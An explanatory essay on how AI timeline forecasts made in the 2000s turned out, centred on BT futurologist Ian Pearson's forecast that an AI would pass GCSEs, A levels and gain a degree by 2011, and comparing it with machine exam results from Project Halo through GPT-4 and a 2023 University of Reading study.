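# How AI timeline forecasts made in the 2000s turned out

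## What an AI timeline forecast is, and who made them in the 2000s

An AI timeline forecast is a statement that AI will have a particular capability by or around a given date. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s, when the field began. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. In the decade after 2000, forecasters included a telephone company's futurologist, inventors, programmers, academics answering surveys, and officials responsible for buying robots. Many of the years they named have passed, so readers can compare their forecasts with what machines could do by late 2026.

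A made-up example shows the terms needed to compare a forecast with what happened. Suppose an engineer says in 2004 that a computer will solve cryptic crosswords by 2014. The *horizon* of her forecast is the number of years between the day she makes it and the date she names, in this case ten. A *resolution rule* is a stated test that decides whether the forecast came true. Hers might be that a program completes, without human help, at least 25 out of 30 daily puzzles it has never seen. The *date error* is the year a program first passes this test minus the year she named. If a program first passes in 2017, the error is 2017 minus 2014, or +3. A positive error means the forecast date was too early. If a program had first passed in 2012, the error would have been −2. If none had passed by late 2026, the error would be at least +12, with the final figure still unknown.

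Most disputes start with the resolution rule. If the engineer wrote only that computers would "solve cryptic crosswords", a friend could point to a program from 2009 that solved half the clues in one puzzle, and say the event happened five years early. A critic could say it still hasn't happened. The date error would be −5 years according to the friend, and +12 years and rising according to the critic. Real forecasts can be even vaguer. Armstrong and Sotala mention one that predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader has to study the paper carefully to find out what would count as an Omega point.

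### Single feats, human-level AI and probabilities

The crossword forecast is about a specific feat, but many of the best-known forecasts are about *human-level AI*, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. The distinction matters because a machine can perform a feat using a method that doesn't help with other tasks.

Chess is the standard example of a specific feat that people expected to show progress towards general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, describes a belief among some early AI scientists that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding human thought. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives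 Simon a date error of +30 years. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and its win brought nobody noticeably closer to a general thinking machine. Forecasts about exams are ambiguous in the same way. Passing an exam is a specific feat with a ready-made marking scheme, yet people tend to pick exams because humans who do well on them can usually do many other things.

"Human-level" is a loose label. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Others used the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges in conversation cannot tell it from a person. When Armstrong and Sotala compared forecasts, they did not adjust the dates of those for AI slightly below human ability or far above it, reasoning that the two kinds were about equally common.

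Forecasters also differ in how much doubt they express. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, gave a single date when he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Another forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. Her *median forecast* is the year at the 50% mark, 2040; in a survey, theEXACT same term means the middle answer. If 2020 passes without human-level AI, someone who predicted it by then is wrong, but the second forecaster's estimate is barely weakened, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance. One outcome can't refute a probability like hers, so testing her forecasts means checking many of them to see whether the events she rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. The match between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen is her *calibration*.

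Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year so that he could put them all on one chart. He used the 50% date where there was one and the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. This distorts some forecasts very little. In 1959, Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989 and a midpoint of 1980. But the same method misrepresents John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, whom a 1977 article quoted as expecting the work to take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range is 2229, but McCarthy meant that progress depended on conceptual breakthroughs, and he could not predict when those would happen.

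### What AI could do between 2001 and 2009

Most people in these years used AI without noticing. Search engines and e-mail spam filters relied on it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in *What can AI do today?*, a passage from the 2010 edition of their textbook, that learning programs classified over a billion messages a day as spam. Chess programs had extended their lead over people since Deep Blue, and Russell and Norvig reported that computers had won the most recent matches convincingly. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, had been on sale since 2002. A lecturer at York University listed it among the field's achievements in slides for a 2011 course, and noted in the same list that good human players still beat the best programs at the board game Go.

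Speech recognition worked within limits. Writing in the trade press in January 2009, Gary Anthes described software that improved as it learned the nuances of one user's voice. Two years later, in the newspaper article *The Machine Age*, Norvig described phones that transcribed their owners' speech quite accurately. No program of the decade could answer an unseen exam paper printed in ordinary English. In the most serious attempt of the early 2000s, specialists first had to rewrite every question in a formal language, so the software did not have to read English.

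Norvig compared AI research to cancer research. He wrote that people had hoped for a moon shot and got steady work on interrelated problems, with no sign of HAL 9000, the talking computer in the film *2001*. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarised discussions among leading AI scientists brought together by the field's main professional association. They remarked that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, given the hopes of earlier years, although they also saw real applications reaching the public faster than before.

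### The optimism of the 1950s to 1970s

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He finds that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and concludes that the failure of the early optimism "was no secret". In the 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules within a narrow field, but senior AI researchers at a 1984 panel warned of a coming "AI winter", and so introduced the phrase.

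Some early forecasts were as bold as their reputation. In 1962 Good guessed that machines able to redesign themselves and set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

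Two of the most famous quotations are less reliable. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem solving or dealing with others face to face, and Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied ever saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". It is still unclear what Minsky believed in 1970,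 and Muehlhauser allows that Minsky's later memory of it may be faulty.

Some early forecasters were more cautious, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The early record is bad, but less uniformly so than people usually say, and it was available to anyone in the 2000s who forecast a date for human-level AI.

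### Five kinds of forecaster

Academic researchers mostly gave dates when asked. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near it. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. Muehlhauser knows of no further survey until 2005. For more than thirty years, the published dates therefore came from people who had chosen to offer one, and about 70% of those in the collection he examined trace back to three groups. As a result, there is very little evidence of what ordinary researchers expected in 2001. The group whose views Horvitz and Selman summarised was sceptical of futurists' more radical claims, including a coming "singularity", a runaway acceleration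 of technology driven by machine intelligence. But its members were discussing how likely such upheavals were, and Horvitz and Selman gave no year for human-level AI that can be checked now.

People who were trying to build general AI themselves knew the technical problems from experience, but they also had the most at stake in the answer. A builder's date is partly a project plan, and Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction: if someone carries it out, it will succeed. This makes a missed date harder to score, because a builder who runs out of money can say the plan was never carried out. Builders are also subject to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Armstrong and Sotala observe that project managers are often quite good at estimating the length of a job if they are not directly involved in it.

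Writers such as Kurzweil based their forecasts on trends in computer hardware. Forecasters using this method, *hardware extrapolation*, estimate how much computing the human brain does, project the trend in computing power per dollar, and find the year in which an affordable machine matches the brain. The method was already in use before the 2000s. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three relied on it. The method is attractive because the trend in computing power had held up very well for decades. Armstrong and Sotala considered the last step weak, because hardware that matches the brain is enough for AI only if nothing else is missing. Forecasters therefore have to show that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many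 of the forecasts lacked this argument.

Governments, armed forces and the robot industry wanted machines to drive vehicles, carry loads, clean houses or look after the old, and they put dates in roadmaps, market projections and procurement targets. Targets are hard to grade as forecasts. An official may set one to push engineers along without expecting them to meet it, and if it slips, the cause may be either a budget cut or a technical obstacle. But a roadmap usually covers a particular machine doing a particular job, which is easier to check than a claim about minds in general.

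The last group is corporate futurologists, whom large companies employed to describe the world their future customers would live in. AI was one of dozens of subjects they covered. One British example is Ian Pearson, a maths and physics graduate who was futurologist at the telephone company BT (British Telecom) from 1991 to 2007, according to his speakers' agency, Talarforum. In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000) looked ahead to 2020 and expected machines to gradually take over both physical and mental work, leaving people to a "care economy" built on human contact.

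In 2005 he and his colleague Ian Neild compiled a later edition from science and technology reports around the world, with long lists of one-line items. Elon University has published extracts for the years 2016 to 2025. In them, Neild and Pearson expected AI teachers to get better results than most human ones, electronic pets to outnumber organic ones, an AI to win a Nobel Prize, an AI to enter the British Parliament, and machine knowledge to exceed human knowledge. The Parliament prediction can be checked against a list of members, but checking the prediction about machine knowledge requires first deciding how to measure knowledge. The extracts include no rules for judging whether any of the predictions came true. Pearson made his most checkable statement about AI in an interview for *Humans extinct by 2040, says BT boffin* (Lee, 2001), where he said that an AI would pass school exams and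 gain a degree by 2011.

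## The forecast that AI would pass school exams and gain a degree by 2011

Lee interviewed Pearson for the technology news site vnunet, which published the article on 19 December 2001. Pearson says in it that by 2011 "an AI body will have passed GCSEs, A Levels and gained a degree". GCSEs and A levels are the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland usually take at 16 and 18, and most students who go straight on to university there finish a first degree at about 21. Pearson was looking ten years ahead, though people sometimes date the forecast to around 2008, which would make it a claim about the next three years. By 2008 he had left BT, and BT's own list of forecasts had moved the degree to a later date.

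Pearson used the forecast about exams and a degree to show how fast the technology was moving, as part of a larger warning. He told Lee that robots would soon be more intelligent than people and might take control of critical assets, and that humans could be extinct within 30 to 40 years. The line under the headline described BT's futurologist as entering into the Christmas spirit, which suggests that the site did not take his claims very seriously.

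Pearson gave no probability for AI gaining a degree, though in the interview he did give one for human extinction. He said the chance would soon pass one per cent, and that this meant people would be wiped out some time in the next 100 years. If he meant one per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so extinction would be likely but far from certain.

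### Two accounts from January 2002

A month later, Wakefield (2002) reported in *Peering into the future*, for BBC News Online, that Pearson expected the first robot to have passed its GCSEs by 2010. He told her that by 2006 a robot would be able to answer "general questions which it hasn't been told beforehand". The robot taking GCSEs would probably print its answers, because he thought speaking them would break the exam rules. It would be ready for A levels a few years later, and for a degree a few years after that. Wakefield noted that most AI research had got little further than teaching robots very basic language skills.

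The date of the degree in this version depends on when the count starts. If "a few" means three and the count starts in 2006, the robot is ready for A levels in 2009 and for a degree in 2012, close to what Pearson had told Lee. If the count starts with GCSEs in 2010, it is ready for a degree in 2016.

Derbyshire, in *Robot stars 'will be the top earners by 2010'*, described a new report of 500 predictions that Pearson had compiled for BT's research arm. According to the article, AI would pass a GCSE in 2006 and A levels in 2007, then gain a degree in 2013, a PhD in 2015 and a Nobel Prize in 2018. The surviving copy of the article is undated, but Molloy (2002) quoted from it in *ROBOT*, a mailing-list post of 18 January 2002, so it had appeared by then.

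Wakefield and Derbyshire were probably writing about the same list, since both mention a prediction that the world's highest-earning celebrity in 2010 would be synthetic. Yet their GCSE dates are four years apart. The dates are compatible, because a robot that passes in 2006 has also passed by 2010, but readers of the BBC article would have had no reason to guess 2006. The dates for the degree are two years apart, by 2011 in Lee's interview and in 2013 in Derbyshire's article. Pearson may have changed his mind, or rounded differently for different reporters. Either way, his dates from that winter were not precise to within a year or two.

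### The 2005 timeline

BT published a new edition of its list, the *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), in August 2005. It gave five-year windows where the press reports had given single years, and decades for anything from 2020 onwards. The table compares its exam entries with the earlier dates.

| What the AI achieves | Lee, December 2001 | Wakefield, January 2002 | Derbyshire, by January 2002 | Neild and Pearson, August 2005 |
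|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE | by 2011 | by 2010 | 2006 | 2008–2012 |
| A level | by 2011 | "a few years later" | 2007 | 2011–2015 |
| Degree | by 2011 | "a few years after that" | 2013 | 2013–2017 |
| Master's degree | – | – | – | 2016–2020 |
| PhD | – | – | 2015 | 2020s |
| Nobel Prize | – | – | 2018 | 2020s |

The exam entries are six of the hundreds of lines in the document, which has 18 subject headings, from AI to wearable technology. Neild and Pearson listed their sources as the previous BT timeline, the web, magazines, conversations with experts and a few newsletters, including one by Peter Cochrane, BT's former head of research. Because they used the previous timeline as a source, they could carry over old guesses without finding new evidence.

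They do not seem to have checked the entries against each other. "Video tattoos" appear under health with the window 2008–2012 and under wearable technology with 2006–2010. The dates also vary for machines that match or beat people. One entry has robots physically and mentally superior to humans in the 2030s, but another has robots with "strong AI" arriving in the 2040s. An appendix of wild cards, adapted from an idea by the American futurist John Petersen, gives 2015 as the earliest date for computers that think like humans.

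Neild and Pearson opened with the caveat that they did not necessarily approve of what they were predicting and were "just saying they are possible". They suggested that readers ask whether each entry was likely and whether its date was too soon or too late, and they said that companies around the world used the list to start workshops and brainstorms. BT also had a commercial purpose. In *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), a blog's copy of the launch announcement, Neild said that thinking about the future of education or lifestyles would affect how BT developed its broadband network.

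The caveat is reasonable for a workshop, but it makes the dates hard to interpret. "An AI could possibly pass a GCSE in 2008–2012" is a much weaker statement than "an AI will pass a GCSE in 2008–2012". The weaker statement might be true even if no AI passed, because perhaps somebody could have built one but nobody tried. Pearson used the stronger form with Lee, when he said what an AI "will have" done. BT's launch announcement also claimed a high accuracy rate for earlier predictions, which makes sense only if those predictions could fail.

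The list has no resolution rules either. The first exam entry is just "AI Entity passes GCSE". Pupils enter for GCSEs one subject at a time, so the entry could mean a single pass in maths or a full set that includes English literature. In 2005 the grades ran from A* to G and all were officially passes, though colleges and employers usually wanted at least a C. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a G in maths is enough or whether the program needs Cs in five or more subjects. It is also unclear how much human help the program may have, such as someone to type in the questions and describe the diagrams. Gaining a degree also requires a university to admit the candidate and agree to award the degree.

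### Where the dates came from

Pearson spent four years designing missiles before he joined BT, according to London Speaker Bureau. In an interview with the travel-industry publication Travolution, he was frank that his method was rough and compared it to driving through fog. A driver may misread a distant shape, but few people would drive without looking out of the window. He thought anyone of reasonable intelligence could do the job, and he said of his long-term forecasts, "I hope I'm retired before anyone proves me wrong."

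Pearson came closest to stating a method in his 2000 paper for BT's technical journal, where he wrote that forecasters who know the development rates of many different technologies can anticipate what will become possible and when. He expected machines to catch up with human intelligence "in overall terms" before 2020, though there would still be a few things only people could do.

The method works well for some products. Suppose a company wants to know when a pocket device will hold a thousand albums at a price teenagers can afford. It can look up how fast the price of memory has been falling and extend the trend to estimate the year. The forecast may be wrong, but anyone can check its assumptions and see which one failed.

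A GCSE is different because it is not obvious which development rate matters. Exam marks would be the natural measure, but Pearson cited no record of machines' marks rising year by year that he could extend. The other option is to use the growth of computing power as a stand-in, which he seems to have done at least once. MikeRose (1997), in *Future Tech*, passed on a digest of a *Daily Telegraph* article in which Pearson expected computers to be more intelligent and creative than people in 2015, "because of advances in processing speed and memory storage". The quotation is third-hand, but it fits the 2005 timeline, which puts a supercomputer as fast as the human brain in 2006–2010 and a desktop computer as fast as the brain in 2013–2017. The timeline also gives 2013–2017 for the degree, but Neild and Pearson drew no link between the two entries, so this may be a coincidence.

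Cochrane doubted that processing power was the obstacle. *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article from around 2000 published by AFCEA, an American military-electronics association, reports his comparison of a laptop with a garden ant. He said the laptop had far more processing power but the ant was smarter, mainly because it had a rich variety of senses. He believed that true artificial intelligence would eventually "spontaneously erupt out of the silicon world" once a system was big enough and had enough connections and randomness. This is a theory of how AI might come about, but it gives no way to work out a year, and school exams play no part in it.

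A forecaster with a causal model of the exam would first have listed what a candidate has to do: read the question and the diagram, work out what the examiner wants, recall or calculate the answer, and write it down in a form that earns marks. He would then have said how well programs did each of these in 2001, which was the hardest, and why he expected it to be solved by a certain year. With that model, readers in 2005 could have checked whether the work was on schedule instead of having to wait for the forecast date.

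### How the dates moved

When Pearson spoke to Lee in December 2001, BT's forecast put the degree at most ten years away. In August 2005 it was still ten years away, based on 2015, the midpoint of the 2005 window. The forecast date had moved four years later in three years and eight months, though the window is wide enough that the shift could be as little as two years or as much as six.

The GCSE date looks steadier. Wakefield reported 2010, which is also the midpoint of the 2005 window, so the forecast went from eight years away to five, as it should if work is going to plan. But this depends on trusting Wakefield's figure over Derbyshire's. Derbyshire's GCSE date of 2006 slipped by four years to the 2005 midpoint, while his degree date of 2013 slipped by only two. On either account, the date for at least one of the two exams changed, and Neild and Pearson's introduction doesn't explain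 why.

The forecast date for an AI earning a PhD moved the most, from 2015 to some time in the 2020s. The dates for some other AI entries also changed between editions, but the comparison is approximate because the wording varies slightly.

| Entry | AFCEA, around 2000 | Derbyshire, by January 2002 | Neild and Pearson, August 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers write their own software | about 2005 | – | 2013–2017 |
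| Expert systems surpass human learning and logic | 2010 | – | 2011–2015 |
| Highest-earning celebrity is synthetic | – | 2010 | 2011–2015 |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2020 | 2017 | 2016–2020 |
| Electronic life has basic rights | – | 2020 | 2016–2020 |
| Artificial brain | 2035 | not before 2035 | 2040s |

The forecast for self-programming computers moved from about five years away to about ten, while the one for machine knowledge hardly changed. In Derbyshire's article, an AI earns a PhD in 2015 and machine knowledge overtakes human knowledge in 2017. As a result of the uneven revisions, this order had reversed by August 2005, with machines expected to know more than humanity by 2020 at the latest and to earn their first PhD afterwards. This may be because the compilers revised each line separately, which is a simpler explanation than universities being slow to change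 their rules.

Pearson's dates for machines that match or surpass people moved little after 2000. In 1997 he had said 2015, and in his 2000 paper he expected machines to catch up with people before 2020. Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) reports that in May 2005 he expected conscious computers with "superhuman levels of intelligence" by 2020. He argued in *The Observer*, as quoted by Elon University, that consciousness is "just another sense, effectively" and that engineers were trying to design it into a computer. He thought such machines could have emotions, so an aircraft's computer might be afraid of crashing. Three months later, BT's timeline listed an AI earning a PhD in the 2020s. Together, the two forecasts imply that superhuman intelligence would arrive before an AI earned a doctorate, or at about the same time.

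Pearson kept his forecast of conscious machines by 2020 after he left BT. In 2009 a reader wrote to Times Higher Education to complain about an article of 18 June in which Pearson had repeated it, arguing that scientists were getting faster at reverse engineering the brain and that technology was progressing exponentially. The reader pointed out that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had predicted in 1962 that AI would arrive by the mid-1990s, and the reader thought it was still nowhere near. Because Pearson kept the date fixed, his forecast could be checked, and 2020 passed without any machine that people generally accepted as conscious.

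### Machines on the school ladder

Pearson's exam forecasts caught on partly because everyone in Britain knows the sequence of GCSEs, A levels and then perhaps a degree, each harder than the last. If a machine is as clever as a GCSE pupil this year, it seems natural that it will reach A level in a few years. Every version of the forecast keeps this order. The 2005 timeline also roughly matches the human pace. The midpoints of its GCSE and degree windows are five years apart, as are the exams of a pupil who takes GCSEs at 16 and graduates at 21. With windows this wide, the match may be accidental, and Derbyshire's dates don't show it, since they put seven years between GCSE and degree.

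Examiners write papers for people. By the age of 16, pupils can follow a paragraph of English, make sense of a drawing, and know that a dropped cup falls and that shops charge money. A physics paper does not test any of this, because nearly every candidate can do it and the marks would not separate strong candidates from weak ones. An exam therefore mainly measures what pupils learned most recently, and in 2001 machines lacked the earlier learning that examiners take for granted. The reader who wrote to *Times Higher Education* made a similar point when he said that the central problem was to give machines a grasp of real-world meaning.

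As a result, a machine's order of difficulty can be very different from a child's. In 2001, computer algebra programs could already solve university-level integrals, but they could not have read a question about a farmer fencing a field in GCSE maths, an exam for 16-year-olds. The time between levels can differ too. A pupil needs two years between GCSE and A level mostly because the extra material takes that long to learn. A computer can store every textbook in an afternoon, so if it is held back by a lack of reading ability and everyday knowledge, it might pass exams at several levels within a short time once it has them.

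The ladder of exams has some use as a forecasting tool. Within one subject and one style of question, a harder paper will usually be harder for a machine too, so it would be surprising if a program did better in A level chemistry than in GCSE chemistry. When machines did pass exams of this kind, some years after 2011, people at least had actual marks to argue about, whereas Pearson's forecasts about consciousness had no comparable measure.

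Unlike the earlier exams, a PhD requires original research, and a Nobel Prize in the sciences goes to a person for a discovery that other scientists judge important, often decades later. A student who does well in exams at 18 is more likely to become a good researcher at 30, but nobody had shown that the same would hold for a program built to answer exam questions.

Readers may also assume that a machine with a degree could do a graduate's job, since a human graduate can usually learn one. Neild and Pearson forecast that a machine would gain a degree in 2013–2017, the same window in which they expected people to start noticing AI as a cause of redundancy. In Lee's interview, Pearson argued from a machine with a degree in 2011 to robots that could wipe out humanity by about 2040. His argument holds only if a degree means roughly the same for a machine as for a person, and he gave no reason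 to think it would.

His most useful statement about exams is probably the forecast for 2006 that he gave Wakefield, of a machine that can answer general questions it has not seen before. The date was far too early, but the forecast described an ability that machines of the time lacked and that every written exam requires. Researchers could have tested programs for it each year, in any subject, without waiting for one to enrol at a school.

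## How machines did in exams, 2003 to 2026

Within about two years of Pearson's interview with Lee, three computer systems took a version of a school chemistry exam. Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began Project Halo in 2002, hoping eventually to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. For the first test, it chose chemistry at the level of Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which American pupils take late in school for university credit. AP grades run from 1 to 5, and many universities give credit for a 3.

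### Project Halo and the cost of a page

Vulcan hired teams from the research institute SRI International and the companies Cycorp and Ontoprise, and gave each the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams had four months to turn the pages into facts and logical rules that a program could reason with. Vulcan then released 100 new questions, half of them multiple choice and half needing written answers. The programs could not read English, so each team spent two weeks translating the questions into its own formal language. A committee checked the translations for missing details and added help.

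Three chemistry professors marked the answers. Most of them gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, which the project's researchers considered comparable to a grade of 3. The average human grade was 2.82.

It would be generous to say that a machine passed something like a chemistry A level in about 2003, eight years before Pearson's date of 2011. AP chemistry is not far from A level in difficulty, but people had done all the reading for the machine, and 70 pages is a small part of the course. The systems also had gaps that a pupil would not have. All three failed a question about the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. The small 3 means that each molecule contains three oxygen atoms, and the 3 in front means three molecules. The systems had the relevant facts, but nobody had given them a method for working out a difference.

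The work also cost each team roughly $10,000 per textbook page. In a later phase of the project, 67 pages covered 11% of the AP chemistry syllabus. At that rate, the whole syllabus would take about 600 pages and cost $6 million, and a team that had finished chemistry would have to start again for history.

*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) described an attempt to make this cheaper. The system, AURA, let scientists enter the knowledge themselves after about 20 hours of training, so the project no longer needed an AI specialist for every page. Other people then put the questions to AURA in simplified English, and had to describe any diagrams in words and break each multiple-choice question into separate parts. In the final tests, in 2008 and 2009, AURA got 47% on new biology questions and 18% on new chemistry questions. The chemistry expert had fitted the system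 too closely to the practice questions, and AURA had no way to store step-by-step procedures, which some questions needed.

A team of three biologists later raised the biology score to 75% on the same questions, so the method could work when people put in enough hours. But the expert who produced the 47% had spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page. Gunning and colleagues published these results a year before Pearson's AI was supposed to have its degree. They thought the technology of the time could not handle the full English of an exam question.

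### Todai Robot and Aristo

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project, named after the University of Tokyo's Japanese nickname. The robot was software, and *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), published in the institute's magazine NII Today, set out the plan for it to get a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and then pass the university's own entrance exam in 2021.

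In 2016 the program took a mock version of the national test, with eight papers in five subjects. It scored 525 out of 950, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016), when the University of Tokyo required at least 80%, or 760. Japanese exam companies convert marks to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The program got 57.1, which would put it ahead of about three-quarters of candidates if the marks follow a bell curve. But its raw score had risen only 14 points since the year before, and at that rate it would have needed another 17 years to reach 760.

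The team abandoned its goal in November 2016, The Japan Times (2016) reported. Noriko Arai, a professor at the institute, said AI was bad at questions that required it to grasp meaning broadly. The program's maths results support her explanation. On a practice version of Tokyo's written maths paper for science applicants, it fully solved four of the six questions and scored 76.2 on the same kind of scale, according to the Japanese education news site Univ Journal. This is better than about 99% of the students who take such a paper. It also worked from the printed wording without human help, which the Halo systems could not do. But maths questions use a small and fairly regular vocabulary, while the national test also included passages of ordinary prose.

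Work on individual exam papers continued after the team gave up on passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. In 2019 a program built by the telecoms company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the national test, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. The Japanese teams had therefore made large gains in reading within three years, although a high score on one paper was not enough for admission to the university.

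The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle was meanwhile working on an easier exam. Its program Aristo answered science questions from the New York Regents exams, which pupils in the state take at several ages. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that Aristo scored above the state's 85% threshold for distinction on the eighth-grade questions, which are for pupils aged 13 or 14. The researchers left out all questions that had a diagram or needed a written answer. Aristo also did no laboratory work, which counts for about 40% of the overall mark.

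Eighth-grade science is about two years below GCSE, so this does not count as a GCSE pass. But the result was more robust than Halo's, because the researchers ran one system on five sets of questions without adjusting it for each, and also tested it on exam papers written after the project began. Aristo combined several question-answering methods, and the newer ones did better, roughly in line with progress in language software over the project's six years. The best used models trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

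### Learning every subject at once

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a text. If a sentence begins "When hydrochloric acid reacts with sodium hydroxide, the products are sodium chloride and", the next word is probably "water". During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the real word and adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to make the right word a little more likely next time. The model can't store every sentence, so the most efficient way to keep improving is to capture patterns that hold across many of them, including some chemistry.

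Developers of a large model pay a huge amount for one training run, but unlike Halo's developers, they don't need a new team for each subject, because the training text includes history, law and biology as well as chemistry. Training on ordinary prose also let the model take questions as examiners had written them, which removed the obstacle that had stopped the earlier projects.

Machines' exam results improved very fast at the end of this period. In December 2022 a team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it was about 17 points below the human average and did not yet pass (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022).

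British exam questions followed within weeks. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT aces UK GCSE History exams to astound teachers and create dilemmas*, published answers to GCSE history questions by OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, along with a marker's grades. "Aces" is an exaggeration, since the copy on the 311 Institute site shows answers that earned five or six marks out of eight, and the marker complained of irrelevant passages and missing terminology in one of them. The answers were still solid passes, written in continuous prose on unaltered questions, but ChatGPT answered only single questions and did not sit a full paper.

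Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score on the whole bar exam, including essays, as 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile of candidates. Among the many other exams it took, GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 in AP biology and AP macroeconomics, and a 4 on the full AP chemistry exam. Halo's teams had each needed four months to reach the equivalent of a 3 on 70 pages of chemistry.

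High marks mean less if a model has seen the questions before. OpenAI searched its training data for the exam questions and found 16% of the AP chemistry questions, 1% of the AP biology questions and none of the bar exam questions. The chemistry and biology grades stayed the same when it left out the questions it had found.

Martinez disputed the bar result in 2023, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises the objections. One was that OpenAI's percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score lower than the July group, so GPT-4's score of 298 ranks higher among them. Martinez also objected that the essay markers had not used the standard marking guides, that the published figures came from the best runs, and that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim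 about its training data.

The point about February candidates is convincing, but it affects only GPT-4's rank. A score of 298 is a pass in every state that uses this exam, regardless of how other candidates do. The complaints about marking and about picking the best runs matter more to whether GPT-4 passed, because they could lower the score itself. They cast less doubt on the multiple-choice half, where markers have no discretion.

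GPT-4's results were also very uneven. It had just passed the bar exam, but it did surprisingly badly on the 2023 JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gives its score on the questions without images as 49 marks out of 229. The exam came out in June, after GPT-4's release, so the questions were almost certainly not in its training data. The exam is so hard that this score would still have beaten an estimated 80 to 90% of the human candidates.

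The Todai program could solve the University of Tokyo's maths problems but struggled with ordinary prose, while GPT-4 was fluent in prose but lost marks on long calculations. Either profile would be unusual in a 16-year-old. Later models closed much of the gap in maths, and by 2025 some had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### University courses

The earliest blind marking of AI work at university level was in 2021, according to a press release from the college-ranking company EDsmart. Professors graded papers by GPT-3 and by human writers without knowing which was which. GPT-3 got mostly Bs and Cs and failed creative writing. A company's account of its own experiment is weak evidence, but the result is plausible for short essays.

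The best evidence comes from an experiment at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023, described in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 33 invented student accounts to submit answers by GPT-4 to real exams in five modules across all three years of a psychology degree. Students took these exams at home, with two and a half hours for short answers or eight hours for an essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-line instruction about length and references, and submitted its answers almost unchanged. The markers did not know about the experiment.

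They flagged only four of the 63 submissions as suspicious. The others scored on average about half a classification higher than the students, where a full classification is the gap between a lower and an upper second, for example. In four of the modules, the typical AI answer got an upper second or a first. The exception was the final-year module, where the AI answers scored near the lower end of the students' marks. This might show that GPT-4 did worse on more advanced work, but that module had only three AI essays.

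The real students could also have used ChatGPT. If many did, the gap between GPT-4 and unaided students might have been larger or smaller than half a classification. The absolute marks are more useful here, because British universities normally pass work at about 40% and these answers scored far above that. The researchers helped GPT-4 a little by deleting reference lists, joining sections of essays together and, for one question, finding a photograph of a revolving door. They also tested only five modules, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could write a dissertation or pass everything for three years.

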